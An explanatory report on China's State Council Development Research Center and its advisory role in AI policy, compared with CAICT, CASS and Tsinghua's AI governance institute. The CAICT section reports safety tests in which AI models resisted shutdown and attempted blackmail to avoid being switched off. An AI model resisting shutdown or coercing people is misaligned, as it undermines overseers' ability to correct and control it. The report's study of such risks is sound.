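# The Development Research Center of the State Council and its place in Chinese AI policy

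## What the Development Research Center is and what it writes about AI

The Development Research Center of the State Council (DRC) is a research institution in Beijing that advises China's central government and the leadership of the Communist Party on policy. The State Council is China's cabinet, headed by the premier. The DRC mostly studies economic subjects such as growth, industry, finance, the countryside and foreign trade, and artificial intelligence is one of dozens of subjects it covers.

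Outsiders care about the DRC's views on AI mainly because it answers directly to the cabinet and might well shape what the cabinet does about the technology. But the DRC gives much of its advice in confidence. People usually infer its influence on a particular AI decision from its rank, which is on the record, and they can easily treat that inference as fact.

### Status and duties

The DRC is legally a "public institution directly under the State Council". A public institution (*shiye danwei*) is a state body that provides a service but is not itself a government department; universities and public hospitals have the same legal form. The Development Research Center of the State Council's *What We Do*, the fullest official description of the DRC's work, lists ten duties. Nine of them end with "providing relevant consultations and recommendations". The DRC can advise, but nothing on the list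 lets it issue rules, license products or hand out money.

The first duty, the broadest, covers research on "overarching, comprehensive, strategic, and long-term issues" and evaluation of how policies are working after the government adopts them. The DRC can therefore be involved in a policy both before and after the decision. Duties two to nine cover the rest of economic and social life, from fiscal policy to climate change. The list does not mention AI. It fits best under the fifth duty, on innovation and international science and technology, though a study of factory robots could as easily fall under industrial policy, and a study of lost jobs under social development.

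The center's tenth duty is to carry out "other tasks assigned by the CPC Central Committee and the State Council". (The Central Committee is the Communist Party's senior elected body, with about 200 full members.) The leadership can therefore order a study of AI whenever it wants, and nobody has to announce it. We can only guess how often it has done so.

The DRC also chooses its own research subjects. Its Academic Committee, made up of senior researchers who elect their own chair, approves key projects, sets topics on which researchers compete for funding, and reviews the findings.

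### Departments

The DRC's *About Us* lists 29 units, none of which has AI in its name. Seven are research departments and eleven are institutes; the others include offices, a newspaper, a journal, a foundation and a publishing house. The publisher's page, *China Development Press*, describes the DRC as a "national high-end think tank". That title comes from an official list, and institutions that hold it have a direct reporting line to the central leadership.

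Two of the DRC's units are the most likely to work on AI. The innovation department, headed by Ma Mingjie, covers digital technology, the digital economy, high-tech industries and international competition in science, according to the DRC's *Department of Innovative Development* (2026). It also carries out "techno-economic evaluations" of major projects, judging whether a big scientific or construction scheme makes sense both technically and as an investment. The Institute for International Technology and Economy, founded in November 1985, "closely tracks global frontiers in science and technology" and uses what it learns to support decision-making, according to the DRC's *Institute for International Technology and Economy* (2026). Both remits are broad enough to include AI, but that is weak evidence of how much AI research either unit does.

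### Origins and people

Around 1980 and 1981, at the start of the reform period, the State Council set up several small advisory centres to help it think about a more market-based economy. In 1985 it merged them into a single body, which later took its present name. Baruch College's *Development Research Center of the State Council* puts the DRC's establishment in 1981, counting from the predecessors, while other accounts date it from the 1985 merger.

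That origin largely explains why most of the staff have been economists. One of them, Wu Jinglian, born in 1930, became one of China's best-known advocates of market reform. Another, Liu He, was a deputy head of the DRC before he rose to vice-premier and led the trade talks with the first Trump administration. Leaders have listened to people who worked at the DRC, but this doesn't show that they listen to the DRC as an institution, since Liu's influence in particular owed much to his personal standing with Xi Jinping.

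Lu Hao, a former minister of natural resources, has headed the DRC since July 2022. His official biography, the DRC's *Lu Hao* (2026), shows him still in the post in July 2026. He has a master's degree in economics, sits on the Central Committee, and also runs the Party leadership group inside the DRC. Five vice-presidents serve under him. The DRC's *Officials*, an older list of the leadership, includes "Vice Minister" after the title of vice-president, so the vice-presidents also hold a senior government rank.

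### The State Council Research Office

Foreign readers can easily confuse the DRC with the State Council Research Office, which has a similar name and also serves the State Council but does different work. The Research Office is an administrative office within the State Council. It leads the drafting of the government work report, the speech in which the premier presents the year's targets and priorities to the national legislature each March. Shen Danyang has headed the office since September 2024.

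The difference matters for AI because much analysis of Chinese AI policy starts from the wording of that speech. In 2026 the new term was "smart economy". China Daily reported in March that the official explanation came from Chen Changsheng, a deputy director of the Research Office and a member of the drafting team. The Research Office is therefore the first place to look for who chose an AI phrase in the work report. The DRC may have supplied some of the thinking behind the phrase, but that would need separate evidence.

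People move between the Research Office and the DRC. Wang Mengkui ran the Research Office from 1995 to 1998 and then the DRC until 2007. Xie Fuzhan, another DRC economist, led the Research Office from 2008 to 2013. The DRC's older leadership list shows a Chen Changsheng as vice-president in August 2023, very probably the same man who was explaining the "smart economy" less than three years later. If so, one of the drafters of the 2026 speech knew the DRC's work first-hand. This is a plausible channel for the DRC's ideas, though it would leave almost no written record.

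### The 2019 report

Research Report No. 108, which Zhang and Wang (2019) completed in July of that year, records the DRC's early view of AI. Zhang Xin worked in the innovation department and Wang Minghui in the DRC's General Office. The report is now a historical document, since it came out two years after China's 2017 national AI plan and more than three years before ChatGPT.

Zhang and Wang treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, which in time changes most of the economy and the balance between countries. But they warn that at this initial stage AI's contribution to growth, and its effect on employment, "may be limited in the short run". Economists' standard explanation for such a lag is that a new technology of this sort pays off only after firms have reorganised their work around it, which can take decades.

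Their comparison with the United States is blunt for a government institution. Chinese AI had developed rapidly, they write, but it suffered from "obvious defects":

- too little investment in basic research
- a weak industrial base
- government data that agencies were slow to connect
- a weak capacity for training people

They also list more political problems. Other countries were increasingly obstructing technical cooperation (the United States had put Huawei on its export blacklist two months before). China had no top-level mechanism for coordinating AI policy. Regulation was imperfect, and privacy leaks and ethical risks had begun to appear.

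Because they see the gains as far off and the foundations as weak, Zhang and Wang recommend a "rational short-term goal" for promotion policy and patient work on institutions, weak areas and regulation, rather than a push for quick results. They call the contest ahead a "marathon-type international competition". Their call for a rational goal can be read as a caution against overly ambitious targets, at a time when many Chinese cities and provinces were publishing their own AI plans.

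Some of the gaps the DRC identified got attention later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Many people in China were asking for better AI regulation in 2019, so the order of events alone can't show whether, or how much, the DRC's report contributed to these rules.

### AI in the DRC's work since then

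Report No. 108 was also number 5,608 in the running count of the whole series, and in 2021 the year's numbering reached at least 394. The DRC's English index, *Reports*, has 99 pages with eight titles a page, or fewer than 800 in all, so an English reader sees only a small part of the output. One page of the index, mostly reports from 2021, has a title on flash memory and national data security, and another has one on the digital economy and one on digital finance. None of the sixteen titles on these two pages mentions AI. Sixteen titles are far too few to estimate AI's share, but they give a fair idea of the DRC's other subjects, which include construction waste, consumer prices, debt-for-equity swaps and family policy.

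More recently, the DRC forecast the growth of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot, in its *China Development Report 2025*, released in Beijing that autumn. According to the Xinhua reporter Zhang Xiaojie (2025), in *报告显示:中国具身智能产业市场规模2035年有望突破万亿元* ("Report: China's embodied AI market could pass a trillion yuan by 2035"), the DRC expects a market of 400 billion yuan (about 56 billion dollars) in 2030 and more than a trillion yuan in 2035, which implies growth of about 20% a year between those dates. The article does not explain how the DRC defined the market or arrived at the numbers, so they are better read as a sign of official optimism than as a measurement.

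The DRC considers the industry to be still at an early stage, but it is optimistic because it believes China can develop models that combine vision, language and action, and can make the main parts of a robot cheaply. These parts are the servo systems that drive the joints, the sensors, and the end effectors, which are the grippers or tools at the end of an arm. The DRC expects the benefits to spread into transport and logistics, manufacturing and commercial services.

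The 2025 forecast is more positive in tone than the 2019 report. Zhang and Wang listed the industrial base among China's weaknesses, but six years later the DRC listed component manufacturing among the country's strengths. Part of the change is real, and part comes from the choice of subject. The 2019 report covered AI as a whole, where the United States led, while the 2025 forecast covers robots, where China has a head start because it already makes so much of the world's machinery.

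The DRC's 2025 recommendations begin with the technical problems that all makers of such robots share. The DRC then wants companies to widen the use of each product according to how mature it is, and to "make up safety shortcomings" through feedback from practice. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and here it most likely refers to machines that might hurt people or fail. The DRC also asks for early measures on employment and ethics. Its approach to safety, deploying in stages and fixing what goes wrong, is reasonable for a warehouse robot, whose failures are visible and mostly small. It would be a poor plan for a system whose first serious failure could not be undone, but the DRC was not writing about such systems.

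Competition with the United States is the other persistent theme. According to China Daily, Wang Yiming, a former deputy head of the DRC, told a Beijing forum in April 2026 that AI had become a new frontier in major-power competition and that US containment had spurred China on. Wang was speaking for himself. The much larger forecast released at the same event, of 29.6 trillion yuan by 2035 for the core industries of the "smart economy", came from the China Center for Information Industry Development, not the DRC.

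On this evidence, the DRC's writing on AI is mostly about industry and international competition, with less on jobs, privacy and ethics. Severe risks hardly appear. Neither the abstract of the 2019 report nor Xinhua's account of the 2025 one mentions the use of AI to build weapons or loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction altogether. Two short summaries cannot show what the DRC has written elsewhere, and its researchers might well put any such warning in an internal report, which only officials see.

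The subject came up in March 2026 at the China Development Forum, the annual conference that the DRC hosts, during a session on AI governance. Li Zuojun, who heads the DRC's institute for public administration, chaired one of the session's panels. According to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the discussion, *人工智能治理* (2026) ("AI governance"), Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, argued that humans must define the future of AI and firmly prevent it from developing abilities beyond human control. Most of his talk was about other topics, including productivity, jobs, energy use and sharing AI with poorer countries. He was a guest, and his remarks do not commit the DRC to anything.

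On the same afternoon Ma Mingjie, the head of the innovation department, chaired a panel on industrial uses of AI alongside a virtual AI host. The speakers included Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能产业化应用专题研讨会* (2026) ("Seminar on industrial applications of AI") reports that his advice on meeting the challenges of AI Plus, the State Council's programme to spread AI through the economy, included speeding up AI's "self-iteration".

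## How its reports reach China's leaders

DRC studies, including those on AI, usually reach the officials who decide policy as internal reports (*neican*), which researchers write for officials and which have limited circulation. Scholars have described fairly well how this system works in general, but they have seldom traced a DRC paper all the way through it.

### Commissioning and review

Some studies start with an order from the leadership and others with a proposal from researchers. Li Wei, then head of the DRC, reported in *Further Promote the Construction of National High-End Think Tanks* (2015) that the central government assigned the DRC 69 research projects between 2011 and 2014 and another 17 in 2015, ten of them connected with the next five-year plan. Over the same five years, the DRC sent the central government more than 2,500 reports, an average of more than 500 a year. One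 project can yield several reports, but the 86 assigned projects probably don't account for most of the 2,500. The DRC seems to have sent the leaders many reports they hadn't asked for.

If commissions still cluster around five-year plans, the DRC may have received another batch during the drafting of the 2026 to 2030 plan, perhaps including some on AI.

The DRC says its Academic Committee organises reviews of key projects while they are under way. The research administration department does the committee's day-to-day work. Li Wei also mentions a "three-level responsibility system for quality review" and a quick-response procedure for tasks from the leadership. He doesn't name the three levels, but they are most likely the research team, the head of its department and the DRC's leaders.

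### The restricted series

Besides the ordinary numbered reports, the DRC's English website carries a "Special Issue" series, which includes a 2018 paper on fighting poverty through culture. The report numbers don't show who received a report or when. Publication can come late. Report No. 390 for 2021 called for attention to rising consumer prices in 2022, but the DRC didn't post its English title until February 2023. Any official who was going to act on the warning presumably received it long before then.

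The DRC's restricted series is hard to identify by name. *Explaining Health Policy Change in China between 2003 and 2009*, Aofei Lv's 2015 doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, describes *China Development Review* as an internal DRC journal that circulates mainly within the central government. But the DRC's *Periodicals* lists a magazine of that name with articles in English taken from its researchers' latest findings. The DRC may publish a restricted Chinese edition and an open English one, or Lv may be mistaken about the journal's status.

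The China Development Research Foundation, which is attached to the DRC, has put its own editing rules for internal publications online. These are the foundation's rules and not the DRC's, and they carry no date, but they give a concrete picture of how such papers come out. The foundation has three series:

| Series | Length in Chinese characters | Contents | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Reference (研究参考) | 2,000 to 10,000 | News of the foundation's work, interim findings and policy advice | A deputy secretary-general |
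| Research Report (研究报告) | 20,000 to 40,000, at most 50,000 | The better reports from tendered and commissioned projects | A deputy secretary-general |
| Research Manuscripts (研究文稿) | Over 10,000 | Staff reports on research projects and experiments | A review group |

After the first review, an editor checks the text two or three times, and one of the top officers of the China Development Research Foundation gives final approval. The foundation then sends the paper out immediately, by post or exchange. It normally takes no outside contributions and won't reprint anything that has already appeared in public or in another organization's internal series. It pays its own staff 300 yuan (about 40 dollars) for a paper in the shortest series.

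The internal reports go to central ministries and commissions, provincial governments, research institutes and the foundation's partner companies. "Internal" clearly doesn't mean secret here, since companies receive them. The list of recipients doesn't mention the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party, so a paper needs some other channel to reach them.

### The Party's General Office and the high-end think tanks

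The main channel to the Party's top leaders runs through the General Office of the Central Committee, which handles their paperwork. For *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, a study of the system, Taotao Zhao (2022) interviewed 18 people: six officials who compile internal reports in local Party offices, nine scholars and three university administrators. She found them through personal connections and then through each other. This method is common for closed subjects, but it can easily miss people with different experiences.

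Since 1985 the General Office has gathered reports from provincial Party offices, the Xinhua news agency and selected institutions. It reviews them daily and edits them into internal journals for the leaders. Zhao writes that a typical report is about 6,000 words long. The author introduces a problem, proposes a solution and identifies who should carry it out, which makes it easy for a leader to pass the paper on with an instruction.

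National high-end think tanks have a direct channel to the leadership through the General Office. Zhao counts 25 of these institutions, which the Party's Publicity Department manages. Her evidence for the direct channel is an interview with a scholar at one of them, who also said that the institution rarely writes for the provincial government, despite repeated requests, because it mainly serves the General Office.

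Zhao doesn't discuss the DRC, but it was in the scheme from the start. According to Li Wei, the central leadership chose it in January 2015 as one of the institutions to try out the new status. A meeting that December discussed the pilot. The new status probably changed less for the DRC than for a university institute, because the DRC had already answered directly to the State Council for three decades and was sending the central government its 500 reports a year.

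It also has a great deal of competition. Chinese universities sent government agencies 8,166 advisory reports in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019, and the agencies accepted 11,539 of the 2019 batch. Local officials want such reports because their superiors grade them on the results. Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region in the north-west, adopted a points scheme for its departments, set out in a 2012 document that Zhao cites:

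- 20 points for submitting at least 20 items in a month
- 5 points for an item that the city's Party information office accepts
- 25 points for an item that the General Office in Beijing accepts
- 20 points for a written comment from a regional leader
- 30 points for a written comment from a central leader

Having a paper accepted in Beijing was therefore worth more to a Yinchuan department than a comment from the region's own leaders. Scholars also have a financial incentive to take part. Some research institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that draws a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. That was about a year's salary for a Chinese academic in 2018.

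### Written comments

A leader's written comment (*pishi*) on a report can turn its advice into action. Wang Shaoguang writes in *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, an extract from a 2014 book, that leaders mark, comment on and forward internal reports almost every day. But Xi Jinping comments on only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of reports the General Office receives each year, one local official told Zhao. That is very roughly one in a hundred. At that rate, the DRC's 500 reports would get about five comments from Xi a year. The DRC very likely does better than average, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

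Comments range from an acknowledgement that the leader has seen the paper to instructions that officials treat as orders. A scholar whom Zhao interviewed had received comments on two reports. On the first, the leader asked for the report to go to a named colleague and told a particular department to deal with the problem. Ministries took it up immediately and soon investigated. On the second, the leader asked officials to circulate the report "to the relevant departments to study", and little came of it.

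A strong comment from a leader can prompt a large response from officials. After Xi commented in 2011 on poverty in southern Jiangxi, in south-east China, 31 ministries sent teams to investigate, and the area then received funding.

Leaders also use comments to ask for new work. In March 1986 four scientists urged the leadership to pursue advanced technology, and Deng Xiaoping wrote on their letter that the matter needed a quick decision. Deng had decided that China should act, but experts still had to work out how. Over the next six months, Wang Shaoguang writes, more than 200 experts drew up what became the 863 Program, for two decades one of China's main schemes for funding high technology.

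A leader's comment on a report does not mean that its proposal has been adopted. The leader may send the report to a ministry that studies it and drops it, or may commission a plan that ends up quite different from the original proposal. If a DRC researcher mentioned that a leader had commented on a paper about AI, we would need to know what the comment told officials to do. We probably wouldn't find out, because the authorities treat the content of comments as classified. Zhao reports that they became stricter about this after several scholars posted comments on their reports online in the early 2010s.

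### The health-care study of 2005

The best-documented path from a DRC report to a decision is in health care. Lv reconstructed it from documents and interviews, including some with officials.

The study began without an order from the leadership. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted a fairly independent institute that was still inside the Chinese system, and Ge Yanfeng of the DRC had a research proposal that suited the WHO. Britain's aid ministry funded the study with a modest 200,000 yuan. The SARS epidemic of 2003 exposed how badly the health system worked and made the project more urgent.

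Ge was deputy head of the DRC's social development department. Ge (2006) later explained that collective farms had paid for rural medical care under the old system, and that this arrangement gradually dissolved when farming returned to individual households. The DRC team argued that the government had then left too much of health care to the market, so costs rose and poor people went without treatment. The team called the reforms "basically unsuccessful".

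In December 2004 the DRC sent the findings to the leaders and the central departments as an internal report, but they did not respond. In March 2005 the team published nine papers in *China Development Review* and gave the study to participants at the China Development Forum, including a vice-premier. Ge presented it there, but again nothing happened. In June the *China Economic Times*, a newspaper the DRC sponsors, published the results over four days, and on 1 July the health minister criticised the market reforms in a speech.

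Then, on 29 July, *China Youth Daily*, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, put "basically unsuccessful" in a headline and ran interviews with patients and a doctor alongside its coverage of the study. The articles set off a huge public argument. The DRC's experts hadn't known about them in advance and were worried. A press report from that summer, available on the website of Peking University's National School of Development, said that analysts found it unusual for a body that advises the cabinet to publish such criticism. But a week after the articles appeared, the State Council, which had had the findings for more than seven months, asked the DRC for a more detailed report.

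In 2006 the government set up a group to coordinate healthcare reform, led by the heads of the planning commission and the health ministry. China Brief's *Healthcare Reform in China* lists the DRC among at least 16 reported members, though the government never published the membership. By late May 2007 the group had received seven reform proposals. According to Lv, the government had commissioned one of them from the DRC, so the DRC apparently belonged to the group that reviewed both its own proposal and the competing ones.

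By then, the debate had shifted towards the DRC's position. Li, Chen and Powers (2012), in *Chinese Healthcare Reform*, date the breakthrough to October 2006, when President Hu Jintao backed a larger role for government at a Politburo study session. The leadership adopted a composite plan in September 2008, invited public comments the next month, and issued the final documents in 2009. The share of Chinese people with health insurance rose from 15% in 2000 to 95% about ten years later.

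Lv concludes that the newspaper succeeded where the internal report had failed. The timing fits, but the health minister had also spoken out four weeks before the *China Youth Daily* articles, and Lv found no evidence of how the top leaders made up their minds. Lv also raises the possibility that they had read the internal report but were slow to act because the issue was so complicated. Lv matches four promises in the premier's March 2007 work report to the DRC's findings, but one of them, rural cooperative insurance, had been government policy since 2002, so the DRC can't have originated it.

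Wang Shaoguang and Fan Peng wrote a book about this reform, but Yang Shen's review points out that they don't examine how much each participant affected the outcome. We can reasonably credit the DRC with putting a blunt diagnosis into official circulation and helping to force the subject onto the agenda, but crediting it with the policy would go too far. The strongest reason for caution about the DRC's rank is that the study went through the privileged channel for the first seven months with no visible result.

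Nobody seems to have traced a DRC report on AI in this way, from internal report to comment to decision, though such a case may exist. We know about the health study largely because a newspaper made it famous and a researcher then got insiders to talk, and no DRC report on AI has caused a similar public dispute.

### Evaluations, lectures and the China Development Forum

The DRC also reaches the leadership by assessing policies already in force. From 2014 to late 2015 it carried out seven special evaluations for the Party's top group on reform, and it worked on ten major policies and outside assessments of important decisions, according to Li Wei. A requested evaluation has an advantage over an unsolicited report because someone is waiting for the findings. AI Plus would be a natural subject for such an evaluation, but we don't know whether the government has asked for one.

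Sometimes a determined individual matters more than any formal channel. In 1984 Cao Siyuan worked at a technology and economics centre that is now part of the DRC. He wanted China to have a bankruptcy law and persuaded a member of the national legislature to submit his draft proposal. Officials passed it to the State Council, which held six seminars and put Cao on the drafting group. Wang Shaoguang recounts that when 41 of 50 speakers in the legislature's standing committee opposed the bill in 1986, Cao sent every member his book on the subject and telephoned them all. The revised law passed that December by 101 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

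China's leaders also hear about AI in lectures by computer scientists. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addressed the standing committee of the legislature. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published his text in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan told the legislators that AI had made great progress in narrow tasks but that general AI was still at its starting stage. He blamed several past slumps in the field on unrealistic goals. So senior officials had already heard similar caution from outside the DRC before its 2019 report.

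The Politburo held its own study session on AI on 25 April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Two lectures are a small sample, and a DRC economist might be the obvious choice for a session on jobs or growth. A leader can also use such a session to announce a position, as Hu Jintao did on health care in 2006.

The China Development Forum is the DRC's most visible channel. It brings Chinese ministers together with foreign executives and scholars. The DRC hosts the forum and helps decide who meets whom. At the March 2026 forum, DRC officials chaired panels on AI, and the speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

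Speaking at the forum does not guarantee that China's leaders will listen, as Ge found in 2005. A year later he told a preparatory meeting for the next forum that the misuse of market mechanisms had produced a gross injustice in health care, according to China Daily's *China seeks new deal in radical health reforms* (2006). By then the State Council had already asked his team for advice, and the view he was explaining in public was gaining support in private. The DRC may well tell the leadership what it hears about AI at the forum, but it would do so in another internal report.

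## How its role differs from CAICT, CASS and Tsinghua's institute

Three other institutions advise the Chinese government on AI, and their work is better documented publicly than the DRC's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a technical research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is the state's large academy for the social sciences, including economics and law. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) belongs to Tsinghua University in Beijing.

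| | DRC | CAICT | CASS | I-AIIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | State Council | MIIT | State Council | Tsinghua University |
| Main audience for AI work | State Council and Party leadership | MIIT, the internet regulator, companies | Lawmakers, ministries, other scholars | Ministries, foreign experts and institutions |
| Main output on AI | Policy studies and forecasts | Standards, tests, certificates, industry reports | A model law, legal and social research | Policy advice, international conferences |
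| Technical capacity | Economic analysis; no known testing of models | Tests models, agents and chips | Legal and social research; no known testing of models | Policy research; computer scientists elsewhere in the university |
| Clearest mark on a rule or institution | None traced for AI | Groundwork for the rules on algorithms and deepfakes | Research behind the clause on delivery workers | The China AI Safety and Development Association |

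### CAICT: standards and testing

CAICT works more closely with regulators than the other three do, including regulators outside its own ministry. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wanted to understand recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It turned to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies, universities and state bodies that CAICT in effect runs. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024), the alliance set up a technical committee led by CAICT to do the work.

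The committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data and respect their choices. It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was offering an official certificate for news recommendation systems. Such a certificate gives a company an idea of where regulation is heading and helps it sell to government buyers, though it doesn't fully protect the company from the law. The committee also collected examples of deepfake software from companies and began drafting ways to evaluate tools that detect deepfakes.

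The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021 and on AI-generated media in November 2022. Sheehan sees the committee's pledges and standards as a rough early version of the recommendation algorithm rules. We can't tell which clauses CAICT influenced, because the CAC did most of the drafting in private and may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. But a regulator did ask CAICT for help on a specific problem and then regulated it. No one has shown that the DRC had a comparable role in AI policy.

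CAICT also has technical resources that the DRC seems to lack. *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on the development of the AI industry") reports that the leading language models scored 30% higher overall on CAICT's own benchmark in December 2025 than a year earlier. CAICT tests AI agents, data sets and chips too. Some of the Chinese chips it tested could run DeepSeek's R1 model about as accurately as foreign hardware could, though similar accuracy doesn't imply similar speed or cost. Such findings would help a government decide how far it can do without Nvidia, but the DRC, as an institute of economists, would have to get them from another organization.

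CAICT's main recent work on safety is *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance"), which it published in January. It asks companies to combine management with technical measures at each of three stages:

- During development, they should check training data, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and test for false answers.
- During deployment, they should scan the software for flaws and add filters that block harmful requests.
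- In use, they should control access, watermark what the AI generates, and watch for incidents.

CAICT runs several of the schemes it recommends. It worked with more than 30 organisations to build a safety benchmark of over a million test items. In its tests, text models gave false answers more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or sound did so more than 30% of the time. It drafted voluntary safety commitments that 22 companies have signed, and 18 companies published details in July 2025 of what they were doing to keep them. It also maintains a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

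CAICT discusses severe risks directly in this report, which the DRC does not do in its published work on AI. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail 84% of the time to avoid being switched off. It admits that companies can hardly calculate the probability that somebody will use AI for biological or chemical weapons. CAICT writes in the closing pages that future AI may surpass human intelligence, and that nobody can be sure such a system would act in line with humanity's core interests.

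CAICT's remedies are much milder than these warnings. It asks each company to set its own level of acceptable risk, which is weak protection against a disaster whose victims would mostly be outside the company.

### CASS and the AI law

CASS has the same legal status as the DRC and is also on the list of high-end think tanks. But it is much larger and more academic, and its scholars often publish proposals under their own names.

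The best known of these on AI is a model law that a team under Zhou Hui of CASS's Institute of Law published in draft form in August 2023. The State Council had announced a few months after ChatGPT came out that it would work towards an AI law (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). The team proposed a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. Companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to file information with the government for everything else. The team also wanted a yearly independent report on the social responsibility of the companies behind the largest models.

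Zhou's team proposed a national AI office to run the system. The CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and others now share supervision of AI, so a company can face overlapping demands from several regulators. One office would make it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. But existing regulators would have to give up powers, and the new office would need technical staff, many of whom work at places like CAICT.

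In 2024, soon after the CASS draft, scholars led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a rival draft AI law. Foreign researchers have paid attention to this debate. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) restricts its government sources to official national documents but makes an exception for two widely discussed proposals for a Chinese AI law, very likely the CASS and Zhang drafts, because they might matter for national policy. The government has so far adopted neither draft.

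China still has no general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise of legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Officials have sounded keener in 2026:

- In March Zhao Leji, the head of the national legislature, said that it would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
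- In May the State Council promised faster work on a comprehensive law in the preface to its annual plan. But China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation of the plan, shows no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission or the 28 in preparation.
- The legislature's own plan, published the same day, asks the "relevant parties" to get on with research and drafting, and leaves open when it will consider a bill. The text is in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development").
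- In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, said that it would speed up the AI law, as IT Home (2026) reported. It held another press conference on 3 November, after which Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation") noted that the country still had no such law.

Three days after that press conference, the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). For now, companies mainly have to follow the CAC's rules on particular uses of AI and more general laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, which now includes a provision on AI.

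The delay has defenders inside CASS. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same institute as Zhou Hui, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should regulate one field at a time and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argued that industries use AI so differently that a law covering them all could end up as a set of empty principles. He proposed first filling legal gaps on data, intellectual property and liability, and later moving requirements such as algorithm registration from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. His approach is close to what the government has done, but he may have been describing a decision that others had already made, and we have no evidence that he caused it.

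The planning ministry's repeated announcements suggest that it has a large part in drafting the law. Because the law affects the whole economy, it is also an obvious subject for the DRC. The State Council may well have asked for the DRC's opinion, but no such request is public.

### The delivery workers

We can trace fairly well how CASS research influenced one binding AI rule. By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant meals, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, together had 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set deadlines and pay. As the companies competed to be faster and cheaper, riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to arrive on time, and some died.

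Sociologists, including Sun Ping of CASS's Institute of Journalism and Communication, had been surveying these workers for years. (Sheehan places Sun at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a separate institution with a similar name.) In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew heavily on work by Sun and others for a long article, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as passing the problem on to the customer.

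In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies then told them to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. In August the CAC included protection for workers managed this way in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and this became Article 20 of the final version. The article requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' rights to pay and rest.

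Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to this clause. Their testimony is much better evidence than the order of events alone, and it also shows that the magazine's role was decisive. Officials had access to Sun's findings before September 2020, and CASS has a direct channel to the leadership, but the government acted after journalists had made the subject famous, as with the DRC's health-care study in 2005.

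The clause had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan said its system now makes four estimates of delivery time and uses the longest. Riders' conditions still seem hard, though the evidence is anecdotal. Over the same period, police detained leaders of riders' strikes. The government would take up workers' complaints when scholars and journalists voiced them, but did not want workers to organise.

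### Xue Lan and Tsinghua's institute

I-AIIG owes much of its standing to its dean, Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy. In 2019 the science ministry appointed him chair of a new national expert committee on AI governance. That June the committee published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy, safety and "agile governance", which means that the government should adjust its rules as the technology changes. In 2021 it added ethical norms, including that AI should always remain under human control, but neither document carries penalties.

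Xue still chairs the national expert committee and also sits on a United Nations committee on public administration, according to the introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls him an important outside adviser to the State Council. The State Council, the DRC's main client, can therefore get advice on AI from Xue without asking the DRC.

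He is also better known abroad than anyone at the DRC who works on AI. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems, and in May 2026 he joined a discussion of the risks of advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill.

Xue's thinking on the economy, however, resembles the DRC's. In a speech that Tsinghua published in July 2026, he compared today's language models to the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only after governments built roads and introduced driving licences, and banks and insurers made ownership practical. Xue expects AI to need similar support, such as rules on who owns data and who is liable for accidents. The DRC's researchers gave much the same reason for patience in 2019.

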